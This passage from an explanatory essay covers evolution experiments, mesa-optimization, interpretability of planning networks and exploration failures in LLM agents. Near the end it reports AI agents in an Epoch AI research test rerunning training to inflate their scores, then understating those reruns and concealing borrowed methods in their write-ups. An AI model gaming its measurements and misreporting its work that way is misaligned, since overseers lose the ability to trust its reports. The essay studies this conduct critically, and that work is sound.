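| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The power law fitted much better. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also accurately predicted the next 30,000, while the levelling-off curve predicted too little improvement.

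Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves' predictions on generations that had not been used to fit them. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, leaving out three that no longer suited the standard method. All nine had higher average fitness at generation 50,000 than at 40,000, and higher again at 60,000. The total gain was 5.1%, compared with 3.9% predicted by the power law and 1.3% by the levelling-off curve. The levelling-off curve allowed a gain of at most 4.3% after generation 40,000, however long the experiment lasted. Refitting that curve would raise its limit, and no finite experiment can rule out a limit, but the bacteria did not level off at the one the earlier data had suggested.

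The experiment is still running. Barrick (2025), in *Return of the coli*, reports that it reached 82,500 generations in November 2025.

### Is there a settled state?

A biologist who observed these populations only briefly would probably have thought they had stopped improving. Under the power law, fitness rises by about 0.1% between generations 50,000 and 50,500, a span of around 11 weeks. Even 40 repeated competitions leave an uncertainty of roughly 0.7 percentage points, so the improvement would be too small to detect.

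*Dynamics of genetic variation in transcription factors* notes that mutations also kept accumulating at an almost steady rate over 60,000 generations while the fitness gains shrank. Some of these mutations do nothing useful. Alexa Morton, who worked with Barrick, found that a mutation with no effect on fitness in the flask had spread from about one colony in a hundred to all 54 colonies on a plate in under 800 generations. It must have spread because it was linked to a beneficial mutation. A steady score is therefore poor evidence that a system has stopped changing internally.

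The reason the gains shrink is less certain. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski reproduced the power law with a model in which beneficial mutations help less in bacteria that are already fit, and lineages with different beneficial mutations compete. *Epistasis and evolution* reviews similar slowdowns in yeast and in viruses that infect bacteria. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve alone does little to distinguish between explanations, including some in which mutations do not directly affect one another.

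Couce and colleagues inserted DNA into more than three quarters of the bacteria's genes, mostly disabling them, and measured the effects. In the ancestors, 0.9% of these insertions were clearly beneficial, compared with 0.5% after 50,000 generations. Earlier mutations had also changed which later mutations were beneficial, making some newly helpful and others no longer so.

Eating the citrate in the flask would have been a large improvement from the beginning, but most *E. coli* cannot do so when oxygen is present. One population took over 30,000 generations to evolve the ability, and none of the other 11 had evolved it by the time of the 2015 study. In 2008, Blount, Borland and Lenski restarted that population from frozen samples, and citrate users evolved again only from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had apparently made the ability easier to evolve. In 2016,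 Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich obtained citrate users within about 100 generations by selecting directly for growth on citrate. The different selection procedure made a rare solution much easier to find, as the warm-up did for a language model solving programming puzzles.

The bacteria therefore support the claim that small steps leave a system adequate but short of the best. They survived at every stage, and the fitter bacteria of generation 60,000 show that those of generation 40,000 were at least 5% below what was possible. But the bacteria do not support the idea that improvement stops once a design is good enough, because a bacterium that grows slightly faster than its neighbours still leaves more descendants, however well they all grow. In training with a pass/fail test, by contrast, the pressure to improve can disappear completely once the system passes.

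Changing competitors complicate this comparison, even though the temperature and medium stay constant. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* studied five mutations that were common early in Lenski's experiment and found that their benefits depended on how many other bacteria carried them. Part of the continuing improvement could therefore be a response to changing rivals. This makes the experiment more like a game-playing system training against copies of itself than a network fitting a fixed set of examples.

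Higher fitness also does not mean better performance by every measure. *The stagnation paradox* notes that evolved populations grown alone produce fewer, though larger, cells than their ancestor. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the competitions by measuring fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation. The long-term trend was the same, but the two measures ranked the 12 populations differently at almost every time point, and which population was fittest overall depended on the measure used.

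### Imperfect bodies and different goals

Discussions of AI often confuse the claim that organisms are imperfect by the standard of fitness with the claim that humans pursue goals other than fitness. Lenski's bacteria are less fit than they could be but have no goals at all, so in the terms used for the delivery robot, they have a training shortfall but no goal mismatch. A person who wants a large family for its own sake has a goal mismatch, but may leave many descendants and so lose very little fitness.

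The usual summary of the second claim is that organisms are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides drew this distinction in 1992, and Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized it among AI researchers in a 2007 essay. An *adaptation* is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. Animals do what their adaptations lead them to do, without calculating whether it will increase their fitness now. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach is usually the sea. On a beach with street lamps, the same behaviour takes them inland, where many die.

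Biologists call this an evolutionary *mismatch*, a trait that worked in the environment where it evolved but fails in a new one. A mismatch does not require a goal, since a turtle could be following a simple reflex, but some adaptations are themselves goals or drives. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) gives the example of hunger, which makes a person want food but leaves them to work out how to open the refrigerator. The sex drive reliably led to children before contraception, but people can now satisfy it without having any. They understand how reproduction works, so they are not planning badly by their own standards. South Korea is a rich country with good medical care, yet its fertility rate in 2023 was 0.72 children per woman, about a third of what a population needs to replace itself.

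Wanting children does not remove the mismatch either. The essay's author wants children but does not want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks to spread as many genes as possible.

Evolution had little chance of producing a desire to spread genes as such. Hubinger and colleagues explain that nothing early humans saw or heard revealed the existence of DNA, so the brain would have needed a built-in model of it. Finding food and avoiding pain are much easier goals to specify, because they correspond closely to what the senses detect. In machine learning, by contrast, a model's input can contain a great deal of information about its base objective, and a language model's input can even include a description of how developers trained it. That removes one obstacle to acquiring the right goal but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

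### How far does the comparison with training go?

Hubinger and colleagues present evolution only as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. It is a fairly strong existence proof, because humans show that a process selecting for one thing can produce a capable planner that pursues something else, but it does not show how often this happens or that gradient descent will do the same.

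Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that forecasts about AI should give no weight to the analogy with evolution. The "sharp left turn" is the hypothesis that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable in many areas while the methods for keeping them aligned stop working. Its supporters often cite how much faster human civilization has advanced than biological evolution.

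Pope's objection begins with the difference between evolution and learning within a lifetime. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Evolution then makes one small adjustment to the genes, and death erases whatever the brain learned. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of their learning through culture, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than the genes. Pope attributes the sudden human advance to culture preserving some of the vast amount of learning that death had previously erased. AI developers have no comparable body of lost learning to recover, because they put most of their computation into directly adjusting the network they intend to use.

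Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained humans in one environment and then released them into another. Each person starts learning from scratch at birth, so ancient and modern people are products of separate training runs on different data, and it is not surprising that they behave differently. By contrast, a language model that behaves well in testing and badly after release would be a single trained system receiving new inputs.

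Zvi Mowshowitz replied in 2023 that the general pattern matters more than the mechanism. He argued that humans found a faster way to improve than the process that produced them, and that AI systems might too. Pope had already agreed in his essay that AI systems could speed up progress by doing AI research or collecting their own training data, but he expected less abrupt jumps than the human one and more opportunity to test for problems along the way. Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that the analogy fits better if AI systems keep learning on their own after release, as people do.

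In-context learning has the two levels that Pope describes in evolution, since a model's adaptation to a prompt is lost when the context ends. But if each token counts as one step, a task of 100,000 tokens has about 12,000 times fewer inner steps than Pope estimates for a human generation. Longer tasks and lasting memory would narrow this difference. Pope's argument is therefore a convincing reason not to treat human history as a forecast, but a less convincing reason to ignore it permanently.

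The objection about separate training runs is also limited. It explains why modern people learn different habits, but the basic drives that guide their learning, such as hunger and the enjoyment of sex, evolved long before the modern world and now operate in a new environment. A closer parallel in AI would be a system whose developers fix its reward signal and then let it learn in a new environment.

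Most of this dispute concerns goals and sudden jumps in ability, not whether training finds the best design. Evolution and gradient descent both work by small steps, and both can miss solutions that require several changes at once, but gradient descent is far more efficient. Selection acts on an organism's overall success, without separating the contribution of each gene. Gradient descent calculates how every parameter affects the score, so it can improve billions of them in a single step. Engineers can also restart a run, enlarge the network or reward partial progress. Researchers therefore can't estimate how far a network will fall short of the best design from the bacteria's remaining shortfall.

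Lenski's methods may transfer to AI better than his results. Developers routinely save *checkpoints*, copies of a network at different stages of training, much as Lenski froze samples of his bacteria. If a network suddenly acquires an ability late in training, researchers can restart from several earlier checkpoints with the data in a different order. If the ability returns quickly in runs from late checkpoints but rarely in runs from early ones, it probably depended on preparatory changes that did not show up in the score, just as the bacteria's ability to eat citrate depended on earlier mutations.

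## What have researchers found inside networks that learned to plan?

Researchers can record every number inside a trained network, change any of them, and run the network again. Several groups have done this to test whether networks that seem to plan really do, and to find out why their plans sometimes fail.

The best-studied case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player in a small warehouse pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on levels with four boxes in a 10-by-10 grid. A network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target, and lost a little for every step. The training was *model-free*, meaning nobody programmed in the rules of the game or a procedure for looking ahead.

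Their best design, called DRC, keeps an internal grid of numbers that matches the board square by square. Before each move, it runs this grid through three layers three times and carries the result to the next move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 96% for a large conventional image-processing network. Letting the network compute for up to ten extra steps before the player's first move raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

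A planner should improve with more computation, but so might an elaborate set of learned rules of thumb. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell the two apart.

### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes, like those that decoded the transformers' layers, on the activity of a DRC network. The probes predicted, for each square of the board, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. To score each possible answer, a probe multiplies the 32 numbers that a layer stores for the square by a list of weights specific to that answer and adds up the products. It predicts the answer with the highest total. Such a simple probe can hardly work out a plan, and similar probes given only the board did far worse. The predictions for all the squares usually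 form connected routes from boxes to targets.

A probe cannot show that the network uses these routes, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan. They added the weights for a chosen answer to the stored numbers, so that $g' = g + w_k$, which raises the total for that answer. They tested this on 200 levels for walking and 200 for pushing a box. Each level had a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. After the change, the player walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer the researchers altered, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random weights of a similar size worked in at most about a third of levels.

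Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test, using difficult levels from the standard collection. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance, and altering the plan redirected a box as intended in 49% of attempts. Changes that would have left a box stuck tended to fail. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all the alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. A probe for the player's own path also predicted fairly well, but altering that path changed the player's step only 7% of the time. Information about the future can therefore be easy to read from a network but have little influence on what it does.

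### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* locates the plan in particular parts of the internal grid, without probes. Each part works as a map for one direction, where a high number at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The network starts routes at each box and each target, then extends them one square at a time until they meet. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along any route that hits a wall and erase its last few squares. An alternative can then grow from an earlier junction. If two routes for the same box compete, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

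Two interventions support this account. When the researchers turned the negative numbers at a wall positive, the network stopped backing out of the dead end and instead drew a route straight through the wall. They also erased what 37 of the maps had stored from earlier steps, which cut the number of levels solved by 41%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to 37 other parts of the grid. Four more networks with different random starting parameters developed the same kind of maps.

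In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compared plans by their value, though they had little confidence in that result. The competition between routes now looks like such a comparison. The network therefore meets the definition of a mesa-optimizer used here, with the strength of a route as its internal criterion. Unlike a transformer that fits a regression to its input, it also chooses actions for their effects on an environment, though only a simple one with boxes.

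### Why the Sokoban planner falls short

Some of the network's failures come from acting before its search has finished. Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving it six extra steps of computation before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with the extra steps, it had been pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

Training has partly corrected this. The player often walks in a circle before touching any box, even though every step lowers the reward. The plan improves about 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments, and giving the network six steps to compute without penalty eliminates about three quarters of the early circles. Like the delivery robot that loses value with each plan it examines, the network gives up some reward for more computation, but on some levels it still stops planning too soon.

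Extra steps help only up to a point, and performance drops slightly beyond 16. Guez and colleagues tested a nine-layer variant on the hardest levels, and it solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes. A conventional tree search, guided by a small network, solved 94% in ten hours. The learned planner therefore missed solutions to at least 14% of those levels, though the search took over 12 times as long.

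The network also uses a slightly wrong criterion to choose a route. It receives less reward with every step, but the strength of a route does not reflect its length. It usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects first. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* shows this by giving the network two routes, of 13 and 7 squares, that each lacked two squares. The network chose the longer one. Six extra pushes reduce the reward by 0.6 points, while finishing the level earns 10, so training penalized the flaw only slightly. More search would not correct it either, because the network had already completed both routes.

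Larger boards cause a different failure. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last part of the network so that it could run on boards of any size, then tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved them on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed on anything larger, no matter how many extra steps it had. The later study found that the signal marking a route fades after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying some of the network's weights by 1.2 let it solve similar corridors up to 25 by 25. The network had already learned how to find a route, but training on small boards had made the signal only strong enough for boards of that size. Training stopped at "good enough", probably because a stronger signal would have earned no extra reward on the training levels.

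The original network handled some unfamiliar levels well. When levels had seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by only 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version with one layer that ran once per move.

Guez and colleagues also found that networks trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on 900,000 did. The researchers attribute this to exploration, because a varied collection includes easier levels that prepare a network for harder ones.

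### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. To study learned planning, researchers remove the tree search, leaving a network that proposes a move after a single pass through 15 layers. The network alone still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the player's move after the opponent's reply. The network stores separate numbers for each square of the board. Using *activation patching*, the researchers replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much this reduced the network's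 probability of choosing the correct first move.

The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In over 10% of the puzzles, setting just one of this head's weights to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5, although the network has about 1.5 million attention weights. A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

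Look-ahead was especially likely in these puzzles, so the results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues also examined only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares that line with others.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the seventh move, which is the player's fourth. The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead, and the seventh seems to be near the limit. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network favour the other, as expected if it considers both. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) is a broader attempt to trace how all the parts of such a network combine to produce a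 move, and it describes pathways that carry out tactics such as planning an attack.

The search itself is probably limited in depth. A tree search can spend longer on a hard position, but a network that answers in one pass uses the same 15 layers for every position.

### Winning moves that the network finds but does not play

Some of Leela's mistakes have little to do with depth. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at which move the network would choose after each layer if the later layers added nothing. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move was the top choice at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these "forgotten" puzzles end in checkmate. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so the failure is not rare among hard tactical positions.

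The look-ahead still works in these positions. Patching the third move's square has a large effect, as it does in solved puzzles, and a probe can identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The network also has a separate output that estimates who is winning. In 97% of cases, this output rates the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose.

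The cause seems to be that the network's late layers favor safe moves. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. When the researchers altered its activity to reduce the weight it gives to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of change raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it also caused some new mistakes.

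Sandmann and colleagues checked whether a badly chosen training objective could have produced this preference. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a tree search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93% of the weight. The network's choice would therefore have scored poorly in training, but such positions probably never came up there.

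The late layers make the network much stronger in ordinary games. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without its last layer 1670. But in rare positions, a preference that works well in most games overrides a correct calculation, so the shortfall comes from how the network weighs what its search has found. Unfamiliar positions expose this flaw, much as odd strategies expose weaknesses in superhuman Go programs. With its tree search restored, Leela can solve the forgotten puzzles if the search runs long enough, but the misleading preference increases the computation needed.

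### Planning a rhyme

Language models write one token at a time, so rhyming is a convenient test of whether they prepare for later words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Activity patterns representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, it wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote one ending in "green".

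*What's the plan?* (2026) divides this ability into two parts. In *forward planning*, a model already represents the coming rhyme when it reaches the end of the first line. In *backward planning*, it chooses words that lead to that rhyme, just as a model about to answer "elephant" has to write "an" and not "a". The study reports evidence of planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Altering the models' internal activity changed both the rhyme and the words before it.

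Two other studies found less. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) altered the planned rhyme in Qwen-3 models, and those with 8 to 14 billion parameters switched to the new one. The researchers then gave an unaltered model the words leading up to the new rhyme. It produced the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words had done little to set up the new one. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the test included only couplets that the models had rhymed successfully. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time, so better preparation could improve its rhyming considerably.

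In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in three families of models, and more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced that activity, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on it. The other models kept using the word they had to rhyme with, which is enough for them to find a rhyme when they reach the end of the line, without choosing one in advance.

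The disagreement may partly come from the methods. Adding a strong signal for a new rhyme shows that a model can follow such a signal, while replacing the activity normally there tests whether the model relies on it. Planning a rhyme in advance looks much less common on the second test. None of these studies shows a model comparing several complete lines and choosing the best, so they are weaker evidence of search than the Sokoban work.

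### Heuristics and incoherent maps

Networks can also do well at tasks that seem to require a procedure without having learned one. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues traced how several language models do arithmetic and found that the models relied on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method such as adding digits and carrying. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and together they make the model more likely to output the right number.

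Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always gave valid routes between new pairs of points, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained streets that do not exist and could not be built. When the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in a hundred, the success rate of a network trained on the shortest routes fell from nearly 100% to roughly two thirds.

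Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found in 2025 that a transformer that could predict the orbits of planets very accurately did not seem to have learned Newton's law of gravitation. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

A network can plan in one task and use heuristics in another, so these findings are consistent with the evidence of planning. Leela's network appears to do both in a single position. But the findings do affect what more computation can fix. The Sokoban network improves with extra computation because its picture of the board is accurate and its search is short. Searching the transformer's map of New York for longer would only find more routes along streets that do not exist. More varied training helped there. A network trained on random drives, which visit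 places that sensible routes avoid, handled detours much better.

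## Do language-model agents settle for less than they could reach?

A language model becomes an *agent* when a program lets it act repeatedly, for example by pressing buttons or running code, and adds the result of each action to its input. Nobody has traced a large language model's decisions as fully as researchers traced the Sokoban network's plans, but researchers can give an agent a problem with a known good strategy and measure how much worse the agent does.

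### Exploring a row of buttons

The standard problem of this kind is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine. The agent has several buttons, each of which gives a reward with a fixed but hidden probability, and tries to collect as much reward as it can in a set number of rounds. It learns about a button only by pressing it, so it has to divide its rounds between *exploitation*, pressing the button with the best record so far, and *exploration*, pressing others to find out more.

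A greedy agent, which presses each button once and then always picks the one with the highest average reward, often gets stuck on a worse button. Suppose the best of five buttons gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other four give a reward of 1 with probability 0.4. There is a 35% chance that the best button gives nothing on its first press while at least one other gives a reward. The greedy agent then never presses the best button again, because that button's average stays at zero, while the average of any button that has given a reward stays above zero.

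Better algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty. A common one, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", presses the button with the highest value of

$$\text{average payout} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $n$ is how often the agent has pressed that button. After 50 rounds, a button that paid nothing on its only press has a value of 2.80, while one that paid on half of its 40 presses has a value of 0.94. UCB therefore gives the neglected button another chance.

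Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave this five-button problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). The models received a description of the task and the results so far, and their parameters did not change. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 behaved much like the greedy agent. In more than 60% of its 20 runs, each 500 rounds long, it stopped pressing the best button early and never returned to it. Some other combinations of model and prompt led to the opposite problem, in which the model kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

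Only one combination of model and prompt explored well. GPT-4 did about as well as a standard algorithm when the prompt hinted that it should explore, asked it to reason step by step, and included each button's average, which a separate program had calculated. The same prompt failed without those averages. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that summarizing the history may itself be hard in more complicated environments. The models are now several generations old, so their failure rates are mainly of historical interest.

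### Calculating the right action and taking another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes of such failures in Google's Gemma 2 models. Each model had 10 buttons to choose from over 50 rounds. When the models reasoned step by step, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 4 buttons on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 2.5. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the tenth round. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried fewer than half.

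The smallest model also tended to copy actions that were repeated in its input. When one action was repeated many times, the model chose it up to 96% of the time, even if it earned little reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from learning to predict text, in which repetition is often a good guide to what comes next.

In one of the paper's tests, the 27-billion-parameter model was told to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every button's value and then act on the result. Its calculation identified the right button in 87% of cases, but the model pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The chess network that finds a winning sacrifice and then plays a quiet move has a similar fault. The paper's test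 shows that the language model could carry out an algorithm when told to, but it doesn't establish that the model had any other reason to prefer the algorithm's answer.

When the experimenters made the models try every button once at the start, much of this shortfall disappeared, and the largest model came close to UCB's performance. It could choose well among buttons it had information about, so its main weakness was collecting that information.

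Schmied and colleagues also trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning. This reduced their *regret*, the payout they lost compared with always pressing the best button. The smallest model's coverage of the buttons fell at first, then rose to 12% above where it had started. It copied the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, when its input contained few repetitions, but it still copied too often when there were many. Adding a bonus of 1 point for each untried button during training raised coverage more, from 50% to 70%. Training the model to imitate UCB's choices worked best and brought its regret close to UCB's.

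Reinforcement learning often narrows what a model tries, as the mathematics experiments showed. It had the opposite effect here, probably because exploring a button early can raise the agent's reward later in the same run, so the reward favours some exploration. The same method also improved the smallest model at tic-tac-toe. Its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, and against a strong search program it went from losing nearly every game to drawing. Better parameters existed for the same network, so the original models were well below their bounded optimum.

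Settling for a familiar button can be reasonable, though. With 20 buttons and 50 rounds, the larger untrained models had lower regret than UCB, which spent so many rounds exploring that it had few left to use what it had learned. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short test. It is also an ordinary stopping problem, because information about a button is more useful when more rounds remain. GPT-4 had 500 rounds and only five buttons, so a shortage of rounds does not explain why it settled.

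Models released in late 2026 seem to learn much more from their own experience than earlier models did. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. This is only indirect evidence about exploration, since a player can improve by correcting its mistakes without trying an unfamiliar strategy.

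### Reasoning that stops too early or too late

An agent also explores while working out a single answer. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and often try several approaches in it. They may drop a good approach before it produces anything, or keep reasoning long after they have found the answer.

In 2025, Yue Wang and colleagues named the habit of dropping good approaches *underthinking*. For each wrong answer, they located the first correct idea in the model's reasoning and calculated what share of the text came after it. If a model writes 10,000 tokens and completes a correct idea by token 2,000, the underthinking score is 0.8. More than 70% of the wrong answers they studied contained at least one correct idea. Making the models less likely to write words that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", improved accuracy without retraining.

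Chen and colleagues proposed a matching measure for *overthinking* in 2024. For each correct answer, they calculated efficiency as the share of the text that the model had written when it first reached the solution. A model that works out 2 + 3 in 20 tokens and then writes another 980 tokens checking the result in different ways has an efficiency of 0.02.

Both measures rely on information available only in hindsight, such as which of the model's ideas worked. A habit of checking may catch an error in a harder sum even though it wastes effort on 2 + 3. Even the best stopping rule for the delivery robot sometimes makes it examine plans that turn out to be useless. Experiments that change the amount of reasoning and then measure accuracy are better evidence of a fault.

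Such experiments have had mixed results. Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets made models more accurate on difficult science questions. Gema and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer reasoning made models less accurate on some tasks, such as simple counting problems padded with irrelevant details. Ghosal and colleagues found that making models reason longer by inserting the word "Wait" made their answers vary more. Hägele and colleagues object that this may not have the same effect as when a model reasons longer on its own.

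Comparing natural attempts at the same question avoids that problem. Hassid and colleagues found in 2025 that the shortest attempt could be up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. A model may write more when it has already gone wrong, so cutting the long attempts short might not have helped. Whatever the reason for the difference, a developer can still use it by running several attempts in parallel and taking the ones that finish first. But in the experiments by Hägele and colleagues, shorter and longer attempts at a question were about equally accurate. Feng and colleagues offer more direct evidence that some reasoning does harm. They found that failed lines of reasoning bias the steps that follow, and that removing the failed lines improves accuracy.

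Researchers have disputed whether models give up. In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. As the puzzles grew, the models reasoned for longer up to a point, then reasoned less, although they had plenty of tokens left, and their accuracy collapsed. Alex Lawsen replied that a full answer for $n$ discs lists $2^n - 1$ moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs, and that models sometimes stated that they were cutting the list short. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that generates the moves, models could write one. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. A score based on complete lists cannot distinguish a model that cuts short a list of thousands of routine moves from one that fails to find the method. Lawsen's objection does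 not explain every drop in reasoning, but it makes the drop much weaker evidence of a general tendency to give up.

### Can agents rediscover a research result?

Unlike someone solving a puzzle with a known solution, a researcher has to decide when a result is good enough without knowing what else is possible. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that put models in this position but still had a known result to compare them with. The result came from a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for training a language model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Since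 human researchers had already found SDPO, an improvement at least as large as SDPO's was possible.

Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that the rules didn't allow, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

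Both models also overstated their results. After failing to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the average. Both models wrote in their reasoning that the repetition would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left its reruns out. Both write-ups described at length methods that had contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

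Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The agents used some of their computing budget to raise the measured score in ways unrelated to improving the training method, much as the delivery robot collects beeps in the basement. Their results therefore reflect both insufficient search and what looks like a goal mismatch.

Before Epoch finished its report, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 also began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. It then presented a change that added little as its main innovation. Neither model fully solved the task. Epoch also gave the text of the paper to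 Fable 5, which still did not match the original result. The models therefore had trouble making the idea work even when they did not have to come up with it.

The test covers one innovation, and Owen and Bye describe the results as early. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a 2026 report on two further case studies, reaches a similar conclusion. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who posed them rejected both results. The report also notes that agents have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify. Mathematics is the clearest example, since a proof checker can check arguments as often as needed and reject faulty ones immediately. In machine-learning research, each test of an idea is slow, expensive and noisy, so an agent can easily drop a good method after a few bad runs or keep a bad one after a lucky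 run.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

An agent that fails may make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues set out to measure the balance between the two, to learn whether highly capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by pursuing no goal consistently, which they call being a "hot mess".

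They gave a model the same question many times. If $y$ is the correct answer, $f$ the model's answer on a particular attempt and $\bar f$ its average answer, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - f\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} \;=\; \underbrace{\lVert y - \bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar f - f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

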